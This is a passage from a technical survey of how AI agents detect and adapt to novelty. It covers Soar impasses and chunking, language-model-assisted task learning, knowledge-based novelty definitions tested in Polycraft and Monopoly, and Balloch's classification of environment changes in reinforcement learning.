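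Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that T-SAL cannot describe what an agent observes, so it cannot represent a robot losing its GPS signal. It also cannot represent a change in another agent's strategy. Extending the language could fill both gaps, since Langley's outline includes perceptual processes and the behaviour of other agents, and the formalism of Dannenhauer and colleagues already includes observations. But if Boult and colleagues are right, any extended language would still leave out some changes, and its designers could not list them in advance.

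## Impasses in the Soar cognitive architecture

T-SAL describes environments but not what an agent knows about them, whereas researchers who build cognitive architectures start from the agent's knowledge. A cognitive architecture consists of the memories, learning mechanisms and decision procedure that stay the same whatever the agent's task. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the oldest and most widely used. Laird (2022), its long-time developer, reports in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar agents have controlled over 20 real robots and flown simulated military missions. A programmer gives an agent a new task by supplying knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, without changing the architecture.

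Soar registers an impasse when its rules do not settle what the agent should do next. Laird presents impasses as a response to incomplete knowledge, not as a theory of novelty, but they imply that a situation is novel to an agent if the agent's knowledge does not determine what to do in it.

### Choosing an operator

A Soar agent acts by selecting and applying operators. An operator can be a physical action, such as moving forward, or a mental step, such as adding two numbers. The agent's working memory holds its current situation, including what it perceives and what it is trying to achieve. Soar then repeats a cycle of five phases:

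1. **Input:** new data from the sensors and long-term memories enter working memory.
2. **Elaboration:** all the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, some propose operators, and some compare the proposed operators.
3. **Selection:** a fixed procedure reads the resulting preferences and picks one operator.
4. **Application:** rules for the selected operator change working memory or issue a command.
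5. **Output:** the commands go to the motors or to other parts of the architecture.

The Soar manual illustrates the cycle with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. Each block can go on top of either of the others, so the rules propose six operators. Other rules can then create preferences that rank one operator above another, mark one as the best or worst available, or reject one. A preference can also be a number that estimates future reward.

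An ordinary rule-based system picks one rule and fires it, so a single rule contains the knowledge of when, whether and how to act. Soar keeps these in separate rules, so an agent can know that two actions are possible without knowing which is better, or know which is better without knowing how to carry it out.

### Four kinds of impasse

Laird groups impasses into three types in his main text but lists four in his glossary, where he separates ties from conflicts. The examples in the table involve the robot that carries trays around a hotel.

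| Impasse | When it occurs | Example | What the agent can learn from resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | A tray has fallen on the floor, and no rule covers fallen trays | A rule that proposes an operator |
| Operator tie | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences do not single one out | Two lifts are free, and no rule compares them | A rule that compares operators |
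| Operator conflict | The preferences contradict each other | One rule prefers the nearer lift, and another prefers the emptier one, which is further away | A rule that compares operators |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one decision to the next | The robot selects "clear the table" but has no rules for doing it | A rule that applies the operator |

An operator no-change impasse can occur even when no knowledge is missing. For example, driving down a corridor takes a robot many cycles, and its only sensible response is to wait until it arrives.

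At an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original state. There the agent can propose, compare and apply operators as usual, but now to resolve the impasse. It can search its memories, plan, or ask a person. If it gets stuck in the substate too, Soar creates another substate below it. Meanwhile the agent still reacts to the world. In one of Laird's examples, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. Only one operator remains, so the impasse ends and the agent moves the block.

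### From an unfamiliar choice to a rule

Laird describes a robot whose goal is to reach another room and which has no rules for comparing the available moves. Suppose the hotel robot is in the lobby for the first time and must reach the kitchen. It has a map in working memory, and its rules propose moving to the corridor or to the laundry. No rule ranks one move above the other, so the two moves tie.

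In the substate, the robot tries each move on an imagined copy of its situation. The map shows a door from the corridor to the kitchen, but the laundry is a dead end. The robot therefore creates a preference for the corridor in the original state. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects that move and deletes the substate, including the imagined copies.

Soar also learns from the episode by a process called chunking. As soon as the preference appears, Soar finds the rule that created it and checks which facts that rule tested. If a fact arose inside the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that produced it, and continues until it reaches facts from the original state. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. In this example the new rule would be roughly:

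*If the goal is to reach a room, and a proposed move leads to a place next to that room, prefer that move.*

The colour of the lobby walls does not appear in the rule because the robot's reasoning never used it. The rule also covers other rooms, since the reasoning depended on how the rooms connect, not their names. The next time the robot faces such a choice, the rule fires during elaboration and no tie occurs. Chunking works only if the reasoning in the substate would always give the same result, so Soar does not use it when the agent relied on numeric preferences.

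The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) summarises the sequence as a type of failure, then a recovery limited to that failure, then reusable knowledge. This roughly matches detection, characterisation and accommodation. The characterisation is limited because the type of impasse indicates which knowledge is missing, not what is different about the world. The robot reaches the same tie whether the hotel has installed a second lift or has always had two.

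### Novelty as an unsettled decision

This theory needs no oracle, dissimilarity function or threshold, because the agent detects the impasse itself. Changes that don't affect the agent's decisions don't count as novel. If no rule tests the colour of a door, a repainted door causes no impasse. A situation stops being novel once the agent has learned a rule for it, so the lobby is novel only until the robot has learned one.

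A theory that treats every impasse as novelty counts too many situations as novel. Soar agents routinely reach impasses in familiar situations, because this is how they break large tasks into smaller ones. For example, a robot that selects "fetch" reaches an impasse, and its rules then propose finding the object, going to it and picking it up. A chess program that has used up its memorised opening moves may also reach an impasse, although nothing about chess has changed. A stricter version would count only impasses that the agent cannot resolve from its own knowledge, which is closer to the formal definitions based on what a knowledge base can account for.

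The theory also depends on how the programmer has written the rules. In the manual's example, the preferences allow Soar to choose among the six moves at random, so the agent never reaches a tie even though it does not know which move is best. Numeric preferences have a similar effect, because an agent that has learned an expected reward for every operator can always choose one, even if its estimates are poor in the present situation. A neural network that always outputs an action would never reach an impasse.

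### Asking a language model

An agent that detects a gap in its knowledge can look to outside sources to fill it. Rosie, a Soar agent in development since 2011, learns tasks from a human instructor, and these have included more than 60 games and puzzles. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent for a simulated office robot that combines human instruction with its own search and the responses of a language model.

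Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, tested the STARS method on a simulated one-armed robot that had to tidy a kitchen, put away groceries and organise an office. The robot needs a goal for each object, such as a mug being in the cupboard with the cupboard door closed. The original agent asked a person for these goals. With STARS, the agent prompts GPT-3 for several candidate goals and checks whether it can understand the wording, find the objects mentioned and physically move them. If a candidate fails, the agent prompts the model again and includes the reason, for example that it cannot see a cabinet. GPT-4 then picks the most reasonable candidate.

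The baseline agent used a carefully designed prompt but did not check the responses. The table gives the share of goals each agent achieved without human help, judged against a user's preferences, and the number of words a person had to supply to raise that share to 100 per cent.

| Task | Objects | Goals achieved, baseline | Goals achieved, STARS | Words needed, baseline | Words needed, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
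| Tidy kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

The checks mattered because the robot could not have acted on most of the model's responses. Over 70 per cent were unusable in the kitchen task, 58 per cent in the groceries task and 85 per cent in the office task. Kirk and colleagues repeated the STARS test ten times for each task and found little variation, but they ran the other conditions only once.

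In the kitchen, many of the remaining errors occurred because the robot could not tell whether a mug was clean or dirty, which determined where it belonged. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume, among other things, that dishes on the table were dirty, the share of goals achieved rose to 92.5 per cent.

After learning with human oversight, the agent repeated each task and achieved every goal. It made no calls to a language model and needed only a two-word command such as "tidy kitchen". The paper says that a missing goal description triggers a query and does not use the term "impasse", but as in a Soar impasse, the agent lacks knowledge, obtains it, and keeps it as a rule.

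In these tests the agent always knew what it lacked, so the goals were known unknowns. Human oversight also kept it from learning goals the user would have rejected. Without oversight, an agent could learn to put mugs in the wrong place, and on its next attempt it would find no gap in its knowledge and have no reason to ask.

### Confident mistakes

An impasse occurs when knowledge is missing or contradictory. If an agent's knowledge is complete and consistent but wrong, the agent acts on it without an impasse. For example, a Soar agent for CartPole might have one rule for pushing left and another for pushing right. A steady sideways force would not cause an impasse, because one of the two rules would still match at every step.

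*Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents* (Laird, Pearson and Huffman, 1996) describes such a case in an agent that combines two Soar systems, Instructo-Soar, which learns from instructions, and IMPROV, which corrects errors. The agent faces a table with a red button, a green button and a light that only the red button controls. An instructor tells it to push the red button to turn on the light. The agent has no knowledge connecting the button to the light, so it guesses a general rule to explain the instruction. Its method of guessing considers objects' types and relationships but ignores features such as colour, so it learns that pushing any button on a table turns on a light on the same table.

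When the instructor later asks for the light, the agent may push the green button, because its knowledge implies that either button will work. It reaches an impasse only afterwards, when the light stays off and no rule proposes another action. IMPROV takes this impasse as a sign that some of the agent's earlier knowledge was wrong.

IMPROV then searches for other plans, starting with those that past experience favours, and tries them until one succeeds. Next it compares the successful plan with the failed one. Both consist of a single push, so the error must be in what the agent knows about pushing buttons. The agent still has to work out why the red button succeeded, since the two buttons differ in position as well as colour. If it guesses wrongly, it will make another mistake later. The instructor can help at any stage, for example by saying "Stop!" before the agent presses the green button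 or by telling it to think about colour. Laird, Pearson and Huffman gave the combined system only enough knowledge for simple examples like this, to show that the approach was feasible.

In this case the agent's rule was wrong from the start, but a change in the world could have the same effect. Suppose the agent has correctly learned to push the red button, and somebody then rewires the light to the green button. The agent pushes the red button, the light stays off, and it reaches the same impasse. The agent cannot tell from the impasse alone whether the world has changed or its rule was always wrong.

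IMPROV's method also requires the agent to run out of things to do. The CartPole agent can always push, and the agent in the fighter-jet simulation can always send another aircraft, so neither would get stuck. Laird, Pearson and Huffman call the method weak because it can report an error when the agent's knowledge is correct but something unplanned has happened. They accept such false alarms because replanning is a sensible first response in either case.

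Correcting the mistake is also awkward in Soar, because chunking adds rules and never modifies existing ones. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the agent's decisions instead of its stored knowledge. In the light example, the old rule about buttons could stay in memory while a new rule rejected the green button whenever the agent considered it.

### Comparing expectations with observations

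An agent can detect a mistake earlier if it predicts the result of each action and checks the prediction. Langley makes this comparison one of four elements that an agent needs for open-world learning. He illustrates them with his underwater vehicle:

- The **performance** element pursues the agent's goals, for example by finding and collecting objects.
- The **monitoring** element compares observations with expectations, and may find that the vehicle is veering to the right.
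- The **diagnostic** element proposes causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them.
- The **repair** element revises the faulty knowledge, for example by giving the vehicle a controller that allows for currents or a new model of its propeller.

Soar's cycle covers performance well, and its substates let the agent diagnose and repair failures, but its support for monitoring is weak. A programmer can write rules that predict an action's effects and compare them with what happens, but Soar does not learn such expectations itself. Laird lists this among the kinds of learning that Soar still lacks.

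If the agent expected the light to come on when it pushed the green button, it could register a failure immediately, whether or not it had something else to do. The fighter-jet agent could likewise have noticed that a missile hit an aircraft outside the missile's assumed range. HYDRA, the planning system that widened its estimate of the enemy's range after losing aircraft, uses expectations in this way.

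Expectation failures can also result from harmless changes, whereas the problem with impasses is that they can miss harmful ones. If gravity becomes slightly stronger, a CartPole agent that predicts the pole's movement will find small errors at every step, even though it should not change its behaviour. Because sensors are noisy and few predictions are exact, the agent also needs an error threshold, which impasses do not require. Finally, the agent can detect errors only in what it predicts. If its model covers the pole but not the cart's battery, a failing battery goes unnoticed until it affects the pole.

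Langley wrote that researchers had studied the four abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. He suggested measuring how long an integrated system takes to detect a change and how quickly its performance improves afterwards. An agent with good monitoring and poor repair would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. He also recommended averaging over tens of trials and introducing the changes at random intervals so that the agent could not anticipate them.

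### Signals from within the agent

Some architectures put monitoring in separate modules. MIDCA, for example, has a layer on top of ordinary reasoning that monitors, reasons about and modifies it. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue against a separate layer in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. The Common Model is an abstract description of what several architectures share, including Soar, Sigma and ACT-R. Laird and colleagues propose that an agent use the same rules, memories and decision cycle for metacognition, which is reasoning about its own cognition, as it uses for everything else.

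The agent would need three additions. The first is information in working memory about how each part of the architecture is doing, such as a failed memory retrieval, low confidence in a result, surprise at something perceived, or an inability to recognise part of a scene. The second is a memory of past episodes, so that it can review how it reached a decision. The third is a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Soar already has episodic memory and uses substates for imagined situations. ACT-R has neither a full episodic memory nor substates, so its programmers reserve parts of working memory for hypothetical situations.

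With these additions, an impasse would be one of several signals that something needs attention. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues also mention unexpected results of the agent's own actions, a signal that IMPROV could not use until the agent was stuck.

The signals can be informative in combination. In one example, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" from memory and registers that the word is uncommon. It then searches its episodic memory and finds no occasion when the word was an answer, but the search also produces a signal that the word is very familiar. The agent concludes that an uncommon word would be this familiar only if it had been a previous answer, so it discards the word. It has recognised that the word is not new without being able to recall having met it.

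The proposal is a framework with worked examples and no experiments, and it leaves open what knowledge an agent would need to interpret the signals. In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator one at a time, opening and closing the door for each. It succeeds every time, so it gets no internal signal from an impasse, failed prediction or low confidence. It reviews its behaviour and learns to leave the door open between items only because its instructor tells it to do better.

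## Novelty as what an agent's knowledge cannot account for

A Soar agent reaches an impasse when its knowledge does not determine what to do. Researchers at Tufts University use a broader test, in which something is novel to an agent if the agent can neither remember it nor work it out from what it knows. A repainted door can therefore be novel to a robot that perceives colour, even if the new colour affects none of the robot's decisions.

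Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, argue that novelty depends on the agent's memory and reasoning. It is not a property of things in the world, which "do not have labels that say 'novel' on them". If an agent forgets an object and cannot identify it at the next encounter, the object is novel again, whatever an observer might expect. In the unified framework, by contrast, the experience tensor still contains what the agent has forgotten.

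### The definition

Muhammad and colleagues distinguish four cases. The examples here involve an agent that gathers materials and makes things from them.

| Case | Novel? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has met the item and remembers it | No | An oak tree like those it has cut down before |
| The agent has derived the item without meeting it | No | A tool it has never made but has worked out from a recipe |
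| The agent could derive the item in principle, but not in practice | In practice, yes | A product of known recipes that would take too long to work out |
| The agent could not derive the item | Yes | A block of an unknown material |

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024), give a formula. Their agent has sensors, effectors, a knowledge repository *K* and an inference operator ⊢. The repository has two parts, *K* = (*KB*, Θ). The knowledge base *KB* holds explicit facts and rules in a formal language, such as where a tree stands or what a recipe requires. Θ holds knowledge in a distributed form, such as the weights of a neural network. The operator ⊢ is a theorem prover when it works on *KB* and "a neural inference algorithm" when it works on Θ. The definition is:

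*ν* is a novelty for the agent if *K* ⊬ *ν*

Here *ν* represents some aspect of the environment's state, either as a sentence in the formal language or as something like an image, and ⊬ means that the agent cannot derive *ν* from *K*. Because *K* changes as the agent learns, a novelty is no longer novel once the agent has stored it. An agent can also overlook a novelty, which is impossible for agent novelty in the unified framework, where the agent's own judgment alone determines what is novel.

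The formula applies only to what the agent can represent, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge is a hard limit on the novelties the agent can capture. A robot without a microphone cannot represent a new sound, so the sound is not a novelty for it under the formula, even though the robot knows nothing about the sound. Boult and colleagues would call it an imperceptible novelty.

### A fence around the crafting table

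Both papers use Polycraft, a modified version of the game Minecraft, in which the agent has to make a pogo stick. In the 2021 version, it cuts trees into logs, turns these into planks and sticks, and builds a tap to draw rubber from a tree. It then combines sticks, planks and rubber at a crafting table. Muhammad and colleagues describe what happens when a fence, a material the agent has never met, appears around the table just as the agent collects its last ingredient:

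1. The agent has derived a plan from its knowledge base, which ends with walking to the table and making the pogo stick.
2. After each action, it records the effects it expects and then senses its surroundings. It expects air in the squares next to the table but observes a fence in each of them.
3. It replaces the false facts about those squares and adds the fact that a fence is a material.
4. It assumes that it can break the fence, because it treats every material as breakable unless its knowledge base marks it as unbreakable.
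5. It makes a new plan, which includes breaking through the fence, and finishes the pogo stick.

If the assumption in step 4 had been wrong, the agent would have found out when it tried to break the fence, and would have reported a second novelty.

Muhammad and colleagues also built an agent that expected the fence, so for this agent the ordinary world without a fence was the novel one. It took an average of 96.0 steps in the ordinary world and 94.8 in the fenced one, compared with 87.7 and 90.4 for the first agent. Knowing about the fence in advance did not save steps. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the agent's model led the planner to find worse plans.

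The 2021 agent added only what it could infer about a new object and did not experiment, so it would never find out if a new kind of tree yielded more wood. Goel and colleagues' agent learns by experimenting. In one test, a new recipe for a pogo stick requires gold, and unfamiliar gold blocks appear in the world. The agent breaks a block, finds gold in its inventory, and records that breaking such blocks yields gold. It can then plan for the new recipe.

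### Gaps and contradictions

The fence gave the agent two kinds of new fact. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026), a paper on the logic of reasoning from surprising facts to explanations, calls a fact an "abductive novelty" if neither it nor its negation follows from the agent's beliefs, and an "abductive anomaly" if its negation follows. The fact that the fence was in a particular square was an anomaly, because the agent believed that the square contained air. The fact that a fence is a material was a novelty, assuming the agent had no belief about it either way. The formula *K* ⊬ *ν* covers both.

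An agent can add a fact that fills a gap in its knowledge, but it must give up some beliefs to accept a fact that contradicts them. Muhammad and colleagues have their agent find the smallest set of beliefs to remove. The definition of novelty also depends on this step, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that believed a square contained both air and a fence, and that no square can contain two things, could derive anything, so nothing would be novel to it.

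Taken literally, the formula also makes ordinary facts novel. An agent entering a room for the first time usually cannot derive where the trees stand, so each tree's position is a novelty. Goel and colleagues accept that an agent may find many such trivial novelties. Their agent mainly investigates those that prevent it from completing its task, but also looks briefly at conspicuous ones. The unified framework instead uses a threshold to exclude small differences.

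### Four effects on the task

Goel and colleagues classify novelties by how they affect the agent's plans. In the table, a plan "succeeds" if carrying it out achieves the task, and *KB* ∪ {*ν*} is the knowledge base with the novelty added.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | No plan derived from *KB* succeeds, but some plan derived from *KB* ∪ {*ν*} does | The traders the agent needs are in a side room, so it cannot make a plan until it finds them |
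| Obstructive | The novelty makes an executor fail, which is the routine that carries out one step of a plan | The agent can no longer collect rubber from the tree tap in the usual way |
| Beneficial | Some successful plan derived from *KB* ∪ {*ν*} is shorter than every successful plan derived from *KB* | A new character, the supplier, gives the agent a finished pogo stick |
| Nuisance | For every successful plan derived from *KB* ∪ {*ν*}, some successful plan derived from *KB* is no longer | The supplier has nothing useful to offer |

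The types overlap. In one test, the supplier gives away pogo sticks and the agent can no longer make its own. Goel and colleagues call this novelty beneficial because the new plan is shorter, but it is also prohibitive because every old plan fails. Every prohibitive novelty satisfies the formula for a beneficial one, because there are no successful old plans to compare with the new plan.

The formula for nuisance has a similar problem. If a change makes the task impossible, no plan succeeds with or without knowledge of the novelty, so the change trivially satisfies the formula and counts as a nuisance. The verbal description excludes this case by requiring that nuisances neither help nor obstruct the task.

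### Tests by outside evaluators

An outside team devised 180 scenarios to test the 2021 agent, each with either a new class of object or a changed property of a familiar one. The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected 84.5 per cent of the novelties. It detected 90 to 100 per cent of the new objects, depending on the difficulty grade, but only 64 to 68 per cent of the changed properties. How often the agent completed its task is less clear. Muhammad and colleagues report an overall average of 56 per cent, but averages of 76 to 91 per cent for the six combinations of type and difficulty.

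The missed novelties included changes to the material of the boundary walls, which the agent did not track and had no expectations about. Whether this was a failure depends on whose novelty the test was measuring, a question Muhammad and colleagues raise when they ask whether a designer is evaluating "the agent's or ours". The evaluators knew that the walls had changed and counted a miss. Under the later formula, the change was probably not a novelty for this agent, since it never represented the walls' material. The detection rate therefore measures how far the agent agreed with the evaluators, not how well it recognised what its own knowledge could not account for.

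The 2024 evaluation used 288 novelties in ten categories: the eight SAIL-ON levels, plus separate categories for attributes and representations. The developers had seen 216 of the novelties. According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, two co-authors from the University of Texas at Dallas ran the evaluation. Each novelty appeared in three tournaments of 50 attempts, starting after the first 5 to 20 attempts.

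The researchers first tested a basic agent that used only symbolic reasoning and experiments, then added two learning components. The behaviour model is a neural network that has learned how other characters normally act and flags unlikely actions. The executor learner uses trial and error to replace a step that no longer works.

| Agent | Tournaments with correct detection | Tournaments with a false alarm | Tasks completed after the change |
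|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| Basic + behaviour model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| Basic + executor learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| Basic + both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

Goel and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. They suggest that the two components interfere with each other because the learner's experiments change the world, other characters then behave differently, and the behaviour model flags this as a novelty, which leads to more experiments.

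For comparison, the evaluators tested a planning agent with no means of handling novelty. Before the change, it scored within 15 per cent of the main agent. Its scores fell significantly afterwards, but the paper gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the main agent's success came from handling novelty.

The basic agent completed 67.7 per cent of tasks with novelties its developers had seen and 57.1 per cent of tasks with novelties concealed from them. The difference does not show how much the developers' knowledge helped, because all the concealed novelties came from three categories (environments, goals and events) that may be harder.

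Success at detecting a novelty was largely separate from success at coping with it. With relation novelties, the basic agent detected the change in 96.3 per cent of tournaments but completed only 48.4 per cent of tasks. With action novelties, it detected the change in 61.1 per cent of tournaments and completed 94.4 per cent of tasks. In one case, the basic agent did not notice that a rival had begun collecting diamonds first, but it did well because its planner happened to put diamonds first too. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from SAIL-ON as a whole that reaction performance does not directly depend on accurate detection, and that characterising novelties did not significantly help agents adapt.

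Some failures resulted from limits on the agent's search. In one test, the agent could not collect rubber from birch, a new tree species, but could still collect it from oak. When collecting from a birch failed, the basic agent did not try an oak, because its designers had restricted that kind of experiment to actions involving a single object, and collecting involves both a tap and a tree. The version with the executor learner found an unexpected solution: it cut down all the birches, so the planner had only oaks to choose from.

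### New actions in Monopoly

Thai and colleagues define a novelty for their Monopoly agent as a change in the environment that the agent can apprehend neither from its knowledge base nor from past experience. This excludes things that were always there but that the agent had not encountered. For new actions, they require that the new set *A*′ share no members with the known set *A* and lie outside the knowledge base. They assume that the agent does not know the new actions' preconditions or effects and must discover them through interaction.

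This makes novelty easier to check, because an action is new if it is missing from a list, regardless of what the agent could infer. An agent that understands trades and rent might work out roughly what a loan between players would do, but the loan still counts as a completely unknown action. The agent also looks for changes to known actions. It recognises a change when an action fails although its preconditions hold, or succeeds although they do not.

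The paper's worked example changes a familiar action, paying a fine to leave jail. The agent believes the fine is $50, so when a player with $500 pays it, the agent predicts that the player will have $450 left. It observes $477 instead. The agent then removes the value of the fine from its rules, tries every value from $1 to $500, and keeps only $23, the one value that matches the observation. A fine of 4.6 per cent of the player's cash would match equally well, but the agent considers only fixed sums.

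The agent could not have derived the new fine before the payment, but it could afterwards, because it already knew that there was a fixed fine and that paying it reduces a player's cash. A definition based on inference must therefore specify whether the agent may use the new observation. In Goel and colleagues' formula, the agent reasons from *K* alone, so the new fine is a novelty until the agent stores it.

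### What the agent could have inferred but did not

Suppose the pogo-stick agent knows how many trees there are and how fast its rival cuts them down, but has never inferred that the trees will run out. The agent is unprepared when the last tree disappears, but the event is not novel under either Tufts definition because the agent could have derived it. An agent that detects novelty by comparing observations with its predictions might still report the event as novel.

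One could change the definition from "cannot derive" to "has not derived". The event would then count as novel, but so would nearly everything else that follows from the agent's knowledge, since no agent works out all the consequences of what it knows. A chess player would have to count every legal position as novel until considering it. Thai and colleagues instead treat a bishop move that a player has not seen before as an instance of a known type.

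Cases are difficult when inference is possible but takes too long. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position follows from the rules, but working it out may take longer than any computer has. For Muhammad and colleagues, the answer is novel in practice. Under the 2024 formula, it is novel if ⊢ stands for what the agent's own program can derive, but not if ⊢ stands for what an ideal theorem prover could derive with unlimited time. An ideal prover would also be a poor test, because no procedure can always establish that a statement does not follow from a set of first-order rules.

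A time limit is a reasonable way to settle this, for instance by counting only what the agent can derive before it has to act. The same agent would then face fewer novelties on a faster computer, which fits the Tufts view that novelty depends on the agent's makeup. The Monopoly agent shows that speed can matter in practice. Its logic program identified novelties very well in internal tests but could be very slow, so Thai and colleagues used a Python version for the external evaluation.

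### Agents without explicit facts

A neural network has no list of statements from which to derive anything. Goel and colleagues include networks through Θ, but they do not define in general what it means for a network's weights to entail an image. In practice, each component has its own test. The vision component learns to compress and reconstruct pictures of the normal world, and it reports a novelty if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold:

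‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*))‖² > *τ*

Here *x* is the picture, *e* compresses it, *d* reconstructs it, and *τ* is the threshold. This test replaces "cannot derive" with "reconstructs badly", which is a matter of degree. Choosing *τ* raises the same difficulty as choosing the thresholds in the unified framework. The researchers set *τ* so that 95 per cent of alarms were correct on novelties they knew about. On another team's novelties, 85.1 per cent of alarms were correct, and the component flagged almost 30 per cent of normal episodes. When it was the agent's only detector in the full evaluation, it raised a false alarm in 34.1 per cent of tournaments.

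Language models that work through a command line are harder still to cover, because no separate component stores their assumptions about the environment. Singh and colleagues describe these assumptions as largely implicit in the record of what a model does. They treat novelty as relative to an agent and its task, since a change may defeat one strategy and be irrelevant to another. Their altered tasks reveal an assumption by breaking it, but only if the model's strategy relies on it. The tests also do not show what the model could have inferred. A model might say, if asked, that a directory can be read-only, and still not consider this while working. Whether its knowledge accounts for the change may then depend on how someone asks.

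The information-theoretic definition of Prijatelj and colleagues does not require explicit facts, so it can in principle cover a neural network. But a tester first has to specify which hypotheses the network can represent, and that may be as hard as finding out what the network assumes.

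## Novelty as what breaks or shortens a known solution

Goel and colleagues count a change as novel when the agent's knowledge cannot account for it, and they compare the lengths of the agent's plans only to sort these novel changes. Other researchers judge a change directly by its effect on solutions. Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024) compares the best solutions before and after the change. Singh and colleagues, who study language models at the command line, start from one solution that worked and look for changes that break it.

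### Barrier, shortcut and delta novelties

Balloch works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. He defines a novelty as a sudden change, previously unseen and impossible to anticipate, that turns one environment into another. He gives the example of a commute, where roadworks may block the usual route or a slow junction elsewhere may become faster. The commuter cannot miss the roadworks, but will discover the faster junction only by trying another route.

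The thesis takes its classification from *NovGrid*, where an agent typically has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Suppose the yellow key opens the door and the quickest solution takes 12 moves. The move counts in the table are invented, but the changes are Balloch's examples.

| Class | Best solution after the change | Example | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Longer | The door needs two keys | 17 |
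| Shortcut | Shorter | The door is no longer locked | 8 |
| Delta | Equally long | The blue key opens the door and the yellow one does not | 12 |

The written definition of a delta novelty requires the best solutions to be "the same before and after". In the example, however, the agent has to fetch a different key, so only the length of the solution is the same. This matters because Balloch defines a task as a reward function together with the set of best solutions. If that set stayed the same, the task would not have changed, and he would class the change as a nuisance.

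Novelties can also be classified in two ways by what changes, regardless of its effect. Object novelties change things the agent does not control, such as doors and lava, while action novelties change what the agent's actions require or achieve, such as moving two squares at a time. Either kind can involve a property of one thing or a relation between several. *NovGrid* provides 11 ready-made changes that illustrate these combinations.

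### What has to stay fixed

Balloch assumes that the number of actions and the size and shape of the observations stay the same. An action that had no effect before may gain one, and the agent may meet observations that never occurred in training, but it cannot gain an extra button or a new sensor. The environment includes everything except the agent's decision-making, even the agent's body and sensors, so a robot with a jammed wheel is in a changed environment.

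The agent's mission and the reward for completing it must also stay the same. Otherwise the classes would make little sense, because a route to one goal can't be compared with a route to another to see whether it is a longer version. Balloch's use of "task" is confusing here. A second lock doesn't change the mission, but it changes the set of best solutions, so by his definition it changes the task. In the more usual sense, where the task is what the agent must achieve, the task is the same but harder.

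### One change, several classes

The class of a change depends on the grid's layout as well as the change itself. Making lava safe to cross counts as a shortcut only if the lava lies on a quicker route to the goal.

"Burdening", one of the 11 examples, is a clearer case. The agent might move twice as fast as usual with empty hands and half as fast when it carries something. *NovGrid* lists this as a delta novelty, which is correct if the agent walks 8 squares to the key and then carries it for 4, because the journey takes 12 steps before the change and 4 + 8 = 12 after it. If the key is 4 squares away and the agent carries it for 8, the journey takes 2 + 16 = 18 steps instead of 12, so the same change is a barrier.

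Balloch classes one change in his experiments as a barrier novelty, but it does not seem to fit. The change replaces walls, which the agent cannot enter, with lava, which ends the attempt if the agent enters it. If the lava fills the squares where the walls stood, the shortest route is the same, because the agent could not profitably cross those squares before and still cannot. Only the look of the squares and the result of entering them have changed. This is difficult for a trained neural network, but a definition based on the best solution does not capture it.

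### How agents coped with each class

Balloch measured how many steps an agent needed after a change to regain 95 per cent of maximum performance. The table gives average results for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method, without any special exploration method.

| Change | Class in the thesis | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly lava becomes safe | Shortcut | 20,500 |
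| Walls become deadly lava | Barrier | 648,000 |
| A different key opens the door | Delta | 1.5 million |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | Barrier | 2.56 million |
| A simulated walker's thighs double in length | Delta | 3.4 million |

The classes do not rank these changes by difficulty, although the environments differ too much for a strict comparison. Measuring solutions by length also does not work for the walker, which has no route to a goal that could become longer or shorter.

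The recovery times for the shortcut are misleading. Balloch tested PPO with ten added exploration methods, and some of the resulting agents never found the shortcut across the lava. He suggests that they had no reason to look for it, because a shortcut causes no drop in performance. Yet ICM and GIRL, which often missed the shortcut, tied with plain PPO for the shortest recovery time, while DIAYN, which found it reliably, took 58,000 steps. Presumably agents on the old route already scored above 95 per cent of the maximum, so they counted as adapted from the start.

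Another of Balloch's measures, resilience, has the same limitation. The thesis defines it as the difference between an agent's best performance before the change and its performance immediately afterwards, without learning. An agent that still fetches the key for an unlocked door shows no loss by this measure. But under the unified framework it has regret, because a better action was available.

Agents also rank differently in each class of novelty. Balloch compared PPO with Dreamer, which learns a neural world model, and with his own WorldCloner, which learns rules about the world. Dreamer adapted fastest when the key changed. When safe lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner recovered equally fast, but PPO never regained full performance. When harmful lava became safe, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, but Dreamer never found the shortcut. Reporting results by class is therefore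 useful, because an average over all three would hide these differences.

### Breaking an assumption

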